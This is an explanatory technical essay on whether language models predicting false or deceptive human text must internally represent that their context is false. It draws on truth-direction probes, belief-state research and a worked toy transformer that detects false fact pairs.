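# Whether predicting false or deceptive text requires a language model to represent that its context is false

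## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Developers train a language model to predict text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it gets better at predicting the next word in a large collection of writing. Much of that writing is untrue, because people make mistakes, lie, tell jokes and write novels. To predict such text well, a model has to continue a falsehood roughly as its author would have. Researchers disagree about whether a model can do this without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the text so far is false. They also disagree about whether such a representation, if there is one, counts as knowledge that the text is false or only as a learned pattern of how false text continues. A *false context* is any text before the point of prediction that contains or establishes something untrue, whether by error, lie, fiction or stipulation ("suppose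 the Moon is made of cheese").

### Prediction and its loss

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty at that position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token:

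$$\ell = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If a document continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. Perplexity, which is often reported instead, is the exponential of this average. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, attributes most of the intelligence of current systems to lowering this figure and wants developers to compare their models by it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that on a sample of OpenAI's own code the figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

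The formula has no term for truth. If the document continues with "Rome", a model that gave "Rome" a probability of only 0.001 incurs a loss of 6.9, even if its knowledge of geography is accurate. A model achieves the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match how text continues, including when the continuation is false.

Models also produce falsehoods because they have learned too little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that prediction training would lead to errors even if every training document were correct, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The question about false context instead concerns a model that has learned its text well.

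### One false sentence, several authors

Consider this fragment:

> The capital of France is Rome. The capital of Japan is

A good predictor's expectations should depend on the source, meaning the author or kind of author behind the text. Someone who named Rome as the capital of France because they muddled two European countries may well know Japan's capital, so "Tokyo" remains the most likely continuation. Someone who knows no geography might write any famous city. A liar wants readers to believe the lie, which favours "Kyoto" or "Osaka" over "Paris", though few competent liars would have started with Rome. A novelist writing about a world where the Roman Empire never fell may or may not have moved Japan's capital too, and one sentence is little evidence either way. In a game of opposites, "Tokyo" is almost ruled out and any wrong city will do. If a teacher tossed a coin to make each line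 of a worksheet true or false, the falsehood about France is no evidence about the line on Japan.

Knowing that the first sentence is false is not enough to predict what comes next. A predictor also needs some guess at why it is false. Statisticians would call that reason a latent variable, because it shaped the text and affects how it continues but isn't stated in it.

Real models do shift their predictions after false context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that it was opposite day and gave it two sample answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on basic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. False sentences have a milder effect when no instruction comes with them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings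 in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) placed either two false or two true sentences before a factual statement and had Meta's Llama 3 8B complete it. The right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after the false sentences than after the true ones.

### Four things a model might hold

A model might hold any of four things that would explain a shift like that. The first is the stored fact, the association in its weights between France and Paris, which it can recall regardless of the context. The second is a falsity signal, an internal feature that differs between true and false text. The third is a representation of the source, meaning what this author believes or is trying to do. The fourth is only a pattern to continue, and a model that relies on it is engaged in mimicry, which means reproducing how false text runs without using the fact that it is false.

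Suppose a model is given the fragment about France and Japan, assigns "Tokyo" a probability of only 5%, and spreads the rest over other capitals. A falsity signal could produce this result if the model compares "Rome" with its stored "Paris" and the mismatch lowers the probability of the capital it has stored for Japan. A representation of the source could also produce it, if the model treats the first sentence as a move in a game of opposites, whose players do not write "Tokyo". This requires a representation of how such players write, but no general marker of falsehood. Mimicry could produce it too, if the training text contained many scrambled lists of countries and capitals. "France" beside "Rome" would then be a cue for that kind of list, and the model would continue with a stray capital, as such lists do.

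The output is identical in all three cases. The stored fact is compatible with all of them, and the falsity signal depends on it, because without it "Rome" would have nothing to clash with. The fact is also learned separately from the signal. The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained had memorised their facts long before any signal separating true from false text appeared in them.

To tell the accounts apart, we need inputs for which they make different predictions. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such inputs in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. One prompt lists solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. Another prompt shows obviously true and obviously false claims with their labels, then tests the model on surprising truths such as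 "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." A model that relies on what sounds true fails this test. Similarly, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" sounds right but is false (the capital is Canberra), so a signal for falsity should respond to it and a signal for odd-sounding text should not.

### From human falsehoods to a truth direction

The worry that language models learn to repeat human falsehoods dates from 2021. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions were meant to isolate imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given the training text. When GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, the cause was poor multiplication rather than imitation. But when asked about smashing a mirror, the largest version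 promised seven years of bad luck, which is what people write, while the smallest replied "You smash a mirror." The best model in the test was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The 58% somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers had removed candidate questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. The trend with size is harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect if models that predict text better also imitate its errors better.

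*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reported that this trend no longer held, apparently even for models with prediction training alone, and that the strongest model tested was probably close to the human level. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier could separate right answers from wrong ones in the 2025 version with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, without seeing the questions. It used only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation contributed most to the accuracy, because the correct reply to a misconception is so often some form of "no". A search inside a model for a sign of truth may therefore find a sign for the word "not" instead if it uses material like this.

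TruthfulQA measured only outputs. To study what happens inside a model, researchers read its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, usually thousands of them, that the model computes at each token and layer. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. In a simplified example with only two numbers per hidden state, "The capital of France is Paris." might produce (4, 1) and "The capital of France is Rome." might produce (0, 1).

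A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from such lists by taking a weighted sum of the numbers. If true statements average (4, 1) and false ones (0, 1), a probe can ignore the second number and label a statement true whenever the first exceeds 2. The arrow from the false average to the true one, here (4, 0), is the truth direction. Steering adds this arrow to the hidden state of the Rome sentence and runs the remaining layers on the result, to test whether the output changes as if the sentence had been true. If it does, later layers use the first number. If the output stays the same, the probe may have found a by-product that later layers do not use.

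Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found such a direction without any true-or-false labels, by searching for one along which the "yes" and "no" answers to a question come out as opposites. They then tried to mislead the models with a prefix of wrongly answered questions. Accuracy for one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held up (82.1% before, 83.8% after). A footnote reports that the models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct. The drop may therefore come from the strangeness of the prompt and have little to do with its falsity, even though the result looks like a model representing the right answer and giving the wrong one.

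Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the truth direction its standard form. They worked with Meta's Llama 2 models and plain statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. To test whether the probes were only detecting how probable a sentence is, they included negated statements, for which probability and truth differ. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. They measured steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored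 0.85 for making the model treat false translations as true and 0.97 for making it treat true ones as false.

That is good evidence that the model represents something tied to truth and uses it, but weaker evidence about what that something is. A direction from text with no factual content, built only from likely and unlikely final words, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They also acknowledge that statements this simple cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", a distinction that later experiments address. They set aside cases where a prompt asks for a wrong answer and the model gives one, so their work covers false statements but leaves open what a model does with a false context.

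### How much "requires" asks for

The claim that prediction requires a model to represent falsity comes in three strengths, and people who argue about it often defend different ones.

The weakest claim is that the output must depend on the context. The opposite-day result shows that it does, and nobody disputes this. But the claim is nearly trivial, because a model would satisfy it even if "The capital of France is Rome" only raised the probability it gives to a city coming next, exactly as "Paris" would have.

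A stronger claim is that the hidden state must carry information about the latent variable. Someone with access to the hidden state at the end of the fragment could then tell, better than chance, whether the text came from a reliable source. The "surer of a city" model fails this test if it treats "Rome" and "Paris" alike. A model could pass without any single component that represents falsehood. The information could be in one place for capitals and another for arithmetic, and mixed with information about style and topic.

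The strongest claim is that the model must represent falsehood with the same feature for capitals, translations and sums, and that its later computation must rely on that feature. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction is the obvious candidate, but recent work makes it look less consistent than it did in 2023. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions vary considerably between layers, emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones, and shift when the prompt merely adds an instruction to judge correctness.

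The dispute concerns the two stronger claims, about information in the hidden state and about a reusable feature. Probes and steering alone cannot settle it, because they show what a particular model has, while "requires" is a claim about what any good predictor must have. Even a feature found in every network studied so far might be one of several possible solutions. An argument for necessity has to show that a model without the information must have a higher prediction loss. Ravfogel and colleagues make an argument of this kind.

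A low loss may not guarantee that a model predicts every kind of text well. Wen and colleagues tested snapshots published from throughout the training of OLMo 3, an open model, on the sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, as it switched between doing the arithmetic and continuing the pattern. Its training loss looked stable throughout. Prompts like these are presumably so rare in ordinary text that failing all of them barely changes the average loss, and the same could be true of false contexts that are rare enough.

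## The argument that better prediction demands tracking falsity

The case for necessity starts from an ordinary fact about writing. Someone who gets one thing wrong, or lies about it, is more likely than the average author to do so again a few lines later. Collin Burns, who led the 2022 search for a truth direction without labels, has put the consequence informally. A model that has seen a lot of correct text should expect more correct text, so it would be useful for the model to track whether its input is accurate, and researchers might then be able to recover this from the hidden states. Burns offers this as an intuition. Written out as an argument, it runs:

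1. False statements cluster by source, so a document that contains one is likelier than others to contain another.
2. Earlier text therefore carries evidence about whether later text will be true.
3. A predictor that uses this evidence has a lower loss than one that ignores it.
4. Training lowers the loss.
5. Trained models therefore come to represent that a false context is false.

The argument assumes that true statements tend to appear near true ones and false statements near false ones, which Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Whether this hypothesis holds is an empirical question. If it does, then by probability theory, false statements in the context are evidence that the next statement will be false, and a model can use that evidence to lower its loss. The least secure step is from there to the conclusion that the model must represent that its context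 is false. The model may have other ways to lower its loss, and it could carry information about a text's source without having anything that marks falsehood.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried out a miniature version of the argument. Three kinds of author, in equal numbers, write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who lists ten propositions that they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, with no indication of who wrote which, and trained a small recurrent network on them. (A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward from each token to the next.)

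The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned that single articles often don't. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible accuracy if the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, because an O-type author would then open with five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and such an opening is indistinguishable from an A-type or B-type author's. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, so the network was using the information about author type to generate text.

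The experiment concerns sources, though, and has little to do with falsity. Nothing in it makes the A propositions true and the B propositions false, and a network trained on the same articles would turn out the same whichever set was true. The same is true of one of Andreas's examples. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas is likely to believe. It could do that without representing whether rutabagas are sentient. Andreas adds that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold a belief of its own about any proposition.

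Fixed sets of beliefs are also easy to learn by association. The network only had to learn which propositions go together, much as a model could learn that people who doubt the Moon landing often doubt vaccines. Clustering would push a model to represent falsity itself only if the errors were so varied that they shared nothing except being wrong.

### What one bit of truth is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues built a corpus in which this holds. Each example contains two claims, such as a country's capital and a statesman's nationality. With probability $\rho$, both claims are correct. Otherwise, the researchers replaced both answers with random draws from a list of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible answers. The truth bit $T$ records which kind of example it is, and no word in the text marks it.

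Compare two predictors of the second answer, both of which have memorised every fact. One also knows $T$. On a true example it is certain of the right answer and loses nothing. On a random example it can only spread its probability evenly over the list, at a loss of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Its average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_T = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

The other predictor ignores $T$ and has to use the same probabilities every time. Its best policy is to give the right answer a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ over the list. On true examples it loses $-\log\rho$. On random ones it loses $\log|\mathcal{A}| - \log(1-\rho)$, because each wrong answer has only a thin slice of an already small share. On average that comes to

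$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} \approx -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)+(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

The terms with $|\mathcal{A}|$ cancel when we subtract, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T}-\mathcal{L}_T \;\to\; -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)=H_2(\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which measures how uncertain $T$ was initially. The approximation becomes exact as the list grows, because a random draw then almost never hits the right answer. With base-2 logarithms the gain is in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale usual for training losses. If half the examples are true, knowing $T$ saves one bit on the second answer. If 99% are true it saves about 0.08 bits, and if all are true it saves nothing.

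The derivation gives $T$ to one of the predictors, whereas a language model would have to infer it from the first fact. This is easy in this corpus because true examples never contain an error. If answers come from a list of 512 and 99% of the corpus is true, the second answer has a 99% chance of being right before the predictor has read anything. A wrong first answer proves that the example is random, which lowers the chance that the second is right to 1 in 512, or 0.2%. If the first answer is right, the chance that the example is random is only about 1 in 50,000.

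Human authors are less clear-cut. Suppose 90% of authors are careful and write falsehoods 1% of the time, and the other 10% are careless and write them 40% of the time. The probability that a randomly chosen author is careful and writes a falsehood is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that the author is careless and writes one is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If a statement is false, the chance that its author is careless is therefore 0.04 / 0.049, or about 82%.

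| Statements seen so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.9% |
| One true | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| One false | 82% | 33% |
| Two false | 99.4% | 39.8% |

A single false statement accounts for most of the change in what a predictor should expect next, and a predictor that ignored it would be badly wrong about the next statement. The average improvement in prediction across all documents is much smaller, about 0.03 bits on the second statement, because most first statements are true and change the prediction little.

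These calculations would be the same if "false" meant "misspelled", because tracking any property that clusters by author helps prediction to the extent that it clusters. Real text contains many other cues to its source. If careless authors also write in capital letters, a model that detects the capitals gains little more from detecting a false statement. Capitals are also far easier to detect, since spotting a falsehood requires the stored fact. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately kept such cues out of their corpus, and contrast it with earlier work which assumed that true and false assertions use different vocabularies. The binary entropy is therefore the gain over a predictor with no other evidence about the text's source. In ordinary text, checking statements against stored facts improves prediction only by adding information that style, topic and format have not already provided.

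### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) to look for evidence that ordinary writing has the structure they assume. In this collection of articles, each mention of an event is labeled as a fact, a possibility or an impossibility. The researchers kept the 71,274 mentions labeled as certain, from 2,913 articles, and counted 2.09% of them as "certain-false". If the certain-false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

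Once one mention is certain-false, the chance that a second is too is 4.3% (0.0009 divided by 0.0209), against 2.1% without that knowledge. The doubled rate is still low, and a predictor that has seen one such event should still be almost 96% confident that the next one happened. One label carries about 0.0003 bits of information about another, whereas perfect clustering at the same overall rate would give 0.15 bits, some five hundred times more. The signal is faint, although the figure for a single pair understates what is available, because a model can pool the evidence from a whole article and these articles average 24 labelled events each.

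The larger problem is that the labels don't measure whether an article's assertions are true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event from the article alone, so a label of certain-false marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. The attack in "The army did not attack the city" would get that label even if the sentence were true. An article could therefore have many such labels and no false assertions, while a hoax that presented all its invented events as real would have none of these labels. The articles are also a poor source of examples of unreliable authors. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, had taken them from Wikipedia, whose editors try to remove falsehoods.

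The clusters in MAVEN-FACT, then, are of events that never took place. This is unsurprising, because an article about a cancelled tour or a foiled plot will mention several such events. Some of the clustering may also come from the labelling, since two groups of annotators who worked on the same hundred documents disagreed on 3.9% of labels, which is higher than the proportion of events labelled certain-false.

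The behaviour of trained models offers a better hint. Clustering as weak as that in MAVEN-FACT would justify reducing the probability of a right answer by a few per cent at most, but false sentences reduce it about 4.5-fold in Llama 3 8B. Either false assertions in Llama's training text cluster much more tightly than non-events do, or the model was responding to something other than an author's reliability, such as the look of a list of wrong answers. The first explanation is plausible, given how much satire, propaganda and fiction people publish. Confirming it would require a large, fact-checked sample of ordinary text.

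### From the best possible predictor to a trained one

Even if falsehoods do cluster, the entropy calculation describes what an ideal predictor gains, and a trained network is not an ideal predictor. This objection came up in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, which argues that predicting human text continues to reward ability beyond the human level. One critic replied that, in principle, one can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function would favour. Another reply describes ChatGPT writing, during a game of chess, that a queen had been captured when it had not, and then continuing as if it had. Chess books rarely contain that mistake. If a model learns chess from text that is almost always accurate, $\rho$ is close to 1, the entropy is close to zero, and training does very little to reward tracking whether the context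 is false.

How near real networks come to the ideal is something researchers can measure when they know exactly how the text came about. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between a few unobserved modes and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer who knows the process but cannot see its mode will hold a probability for each mode and revise these as tokens arrive. That list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, written $\eta$. When the token $x$ appears, the new belief state is

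$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ is a table giving, for each pair of modes, the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one to the other. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to 1. The careful and careless authors are a simple case, with two modes and no movement between them. The observer starts at (0.9, 0.1). A false statement multiplies the entries by 0.01 and 0.4, which gives (0.009, 0.04). Dividing by their sum, 0.049, gives (0.18, 0.82).

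One of the processes, called Mess3, has three modes and three tokens. A belief about which mode the process is in can be plotted as a point inside a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear map from the transformer's hidden states, which had 64 numbers each, to points in the triangle, and the map they found reproduced the fractal. The fractal sharpened gradually over training and also appeared in data they had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to a blob in the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

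In Mess3, belief states line up closely with next-token probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway, so the network might be representing only those probabilities. Another process, RRXOR, separates the two. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. The second bit is random whatever the first was, so a network that retained only its next-token probabilities after the first bit would lose that bit and could not predict the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

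The same reasoning applies to false context. An author who has just called Rome the capital of France may spend the next paragraph on French cheese, where careful and careless authors write much the same words. The difference matters again when the author names the capital of Japan, and a predictor that had stopped tracking the author's carelessness would predict that name less well.

A theorem shows that a recurrent network that predicts each next token as well as possible must hold in its hidden state all the information from earlier tokens that helps predict later ones. A transformer may not have to, because it can access all earlier tokens at every step. It could wait until Japan comes up to compare "Rome" with "Paris". Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis, which their results support. For RRXOR, they could read the belief state only from all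 the layers together, not from any single layer. In the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the signal for falsity was often much stronger at the next subject, where it was needed for the prediction, than at the false answer.

These processes had at most five modes and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, write 400,000 short documents while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours. The documents read like ordinary, slightly rambling web text, and no reader would notice the latent variable, which is the active direction. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on these documents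 alone.

A linear map from this model's hidden states accounted for about half of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs (R² of 0.49). It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer, which knew both the switching rule and the writing model's exact probabilities. So a small model trained on a modest amount of text can pick up a variable even when each token gives only 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about it. However, a probe can also read a variable from a model that never had to track it. In a control experiment, a probe identified the active direction at better than chance in a model trained on documents written without steering, because the eight directions were already ordinary features of language.

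Even those faint traces carry hundreds of times more information than one MAVEN-FACT label carries about another. Ravfogel and colleagues found that their networks still learned to separate true from false when only one example in a thousand was random, where the truth bit provides about 0.011 bits of information. No experiment here goes as low as 0.0003 bits. But large models train on far more text. Jerpelea's corpus had about 100 million tokens, and OLMo 3 had trained on more than twenty thousand times as many by the time it showed the swings that Wen and colleagues recorded. A large model may therefore easily learn a signal that is too weak for a small one.

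### One feature or many

Suppose that a model does approach the ideal belief state. What it then has is not necessarily a marker of falsehood. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives the general definition: a belief state is any summary $b_t$ of the text so far from which one can predict the whole future as well as from the text itself,

$$P(\text{future}\mid b_t)=P(\text{future}\mid \text{text so far})$$

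The definition groups contexts by what follows them, so falsity matters only as far as it changes the continuation. A true context and a false one may share a belief state if they have the same continuations. A lie and a joke that make the same false claim need different belief states because their continuations differ.

The theory also doesn't specify how a model must encode belief states. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear maps that researchers find reflect what training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues also caution that a single belief state may involve several features, and one feature may recur in many belief states. The definition therefore leaves open whether a model represents falsity with one general feature or a separate one for each topic.

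Some evidence suggests that training tends to produce networks that track independent processes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, so that nothing in the data showed there were five. A network could track every combination of modes jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. The trained transformers used about 11 and represented the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces, even when they had ample room for the joint version.

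Tracking the processes separately loses no accuracy as long as they remain independent given the observed tokens. To break this condition, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes come to depend on each other, and tracking them separately makes its predictions less accurate. The networks still learned to track the processes separately within a few hundred steps. They kept doing so when there was little noise, but slowly added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy when there was more.

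An author's truthfulness clearly isn't independent of topic and style in this sense. A flat-earther may be wrong about astronomy but reliable about bus timetables, and a novelist invents people more freely than cities. If truthfulness were independent, one general feature for it would be the most compact solution and would lose no information. By analogy with the noisy experiment, we might expect a rough general feature to form early in training and topic-specific corrections to accumulate later. That would fit both the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found and the inconsistencies that Poulis and colleagues found in it, but it extrapolates from networks that predict artificial tokens in sequences of eight.

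### Lies that test the argument

A memoirist might take two years off their age in the first chapter, be honest about everything else and never mention their age again. The rest of the book would read the same if the stated age were true, so an ideal predictor can discard the fact that it was false. A trained model that has learned the author's date of birth might still register the discrepancy, because doing so helps it predict other documents, but it doesn't need to do so to predict this one. Even if the age comes up again, the model needs only the age the author claimed, because a consistent liar will repeat it.

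Other lies are undetectable. A witness writes, "I was at home all evening." Suppose that 5% of witnesses who write this are lying, and that the liars word their statements exactly as honest witnesses do. Every sentence is equally probable from either kind of witness, so the chance of a lie stays at 5% however long the statement is. A good predictor should keep assigning a 5% chance to a lie, in case the document ends with a confession. But it cannot represent that this particular statement is false, since nothing in its input or stored facts distinguishes the statement from a true one. In contrast, a model can recognize that "The capital of France is Rome" is false because it has stored the fact that the capital is Paris.

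The argument is much stronger when the speaker is a skilled liar with something specific to hide. Suppose a thief in a story buries a stolen ring under the shed, and the police later ask the thief where to look. The possible answers are the house, the car, the office and the shed. An innocent person is equally likely to name any of the four, so a predictor's expected loss is 2 bits. The thief is equally likely to name any place except the shed, which lowers the expected loss to 1.58 bits. Only a predictor that has tracked where the ring is can reach the lower figure. A bare flag for "this speaker is lying" would be useless, because the prediction improves only if the shed is ruled out.

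To predict the text in this case, the model must track both the hidden truth and the speaker's wish to conceal it. But that truth holds only within the story, and the model learned it from the story a few pages earlier. The case doesn't require a feature shared by the claim about the shed and false claims about capitals or sums.

The thief's story also has a reliable narrator and an unreliable character, so a single true-or-false label could not describe the whole document. A version of GPT-3 handled a simple case of this kind in 2022. Andreas gave it a passage in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum chamber. When the passage called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the passage described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added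 that this was incorrect and explained why. It gave the character a false belief while keeping the narrator's account true. But textbooks often present naive predictions and then correct them, so the model could have produced the same passage by mimicry.

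## How a small transformer learns to mark false statements

A model that would predict better if it knew whether its context was true still needs a way to find out. Each example in the corpus that Ravfogel and colleagues built has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Some examples have random attributes, and no wording marks them, so a network can detect one only by checking the first attribute against a stored fact. The researchers began with a network simple enough that one can read this check directly from its weights.

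### A true pair cancels

Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The simplified network has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. At each position, the attention layer takes an equally weighted average of the contributions from all the tokens so far. The value matrix, a table of weights, determines those contributions and is the only part that training changes.

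The hidden state has an input entry and an output entry for every word. Input entries record which word the network is reading. Output entries determine the prediction, so a high number in Tokyo's output entry makes "Tokyo" more probable. After training, a subject adds to the output entry of its right attribute and subtracts from its own input entry. An attribute does the opposite: it subtracts from its own output entry and adds to the input entry of the subject it belongs to. If all of these contributions have size 1, they look like this:

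| | France (input) | Italy (input) | Paris (output) | Rome (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France contributes | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Paris contributes | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rome contributes | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| France + Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France + Rome | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The true pair leaves no non-zero entries, while the false pair leaves four. The squared size of the result (the sum of its squared entries) is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false pair. In the output entries, the network in effect subtracts the attribute it read from the attribute it had stored.

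The contributions don't have to be equal for this to work. Write $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the sizes of the subject's and the attribute's contributions to the input entries, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for their contributions to the output entries. Then

$$\|\text{false pair}\|^2-\|\text{true pair}\|^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$$

which is positive whenever all four are, and equals 4 when all four are 1.

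### How size becomes confidence

Before predicting, the network normalises its hidden state by dividing every entry by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Anything left over from the first pair increases that sum and so shrinks all the other entries, including the one for the answer.

At "Japan", the network has to predict the capital, and attention averages over three tokens, which cuts each contribution to a third. This example assumes that the contributions have grown to size 3 during training, so that each arrives with size 1, and it ignores what the positions themselves contribute. After "France, Paris, Japan", the hidden state has a 1 that marks the third position, a 1 in Tokyo's output entry, and zeros elsewhere. Its size is √2, or 1.41, so normalisation reduces Tokyo's entry to 0.71. After "France, Rome, Japan", the four leftover entries raise the size to √6, or 2.45,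 and Tokyo's entry drops to 0.41. Paris's output entry, which is one of the leftovers, is also 0.41.

The network then multiplies these entries by a fixed factor and exponentiates them to get probabilities, which magnifies the difference. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the factor is about 9, and "Tokyo" gets a probability of 94% after the true pair. After the false pair, "Tokyo" and "Paris" each get 35%.

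Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this happens in any network whose value matrix has this structure. After a true pair, the right answer for the second subject scores higher than every alternative. After a false pair, it only ties with the right answer for the first subject. The network then gives its stored answer less probability, but it still gives the two tied capitals too much. In a random example every attribute is equally likely, so the best prediction would give each of the 20 a probability of 5%.

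Another theorem shows that no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones in this network without normalisation, but that one can with normalisation. Before normalisation, the hidden state for a pair is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The hidden states for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it gives the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false ones, and no cut-off can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

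Normalisation removes the obstacle because it divides each pair's hidden state by a different amount. In the example, the entry that marks the third position is 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one, so a probe could classify every case from that entry alone. Although the entry has nothing to do with geography or truth, it separates true from false only because everything in the hidden state shrinks when the first pair fails to cancel.

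### What the training runs found

This structure also emerges from training. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a version without position markers, three large training steps are enough to produce it. The false examples contribute almost nothing to those steps.

The mathematics suggests that the falsity signal starts out as a by-product of reducing noise from true statements. When the network predicts Japan's capital, France's contribution is noise, and normalisation makes that noise weaken the prediction. In true text Paris always follows France, so training can reduce the noise by giving Paris a contribution that cancels France's. Rome's contribution is suited to cancelling Italy's, so when Italy is absent it only adds noise.

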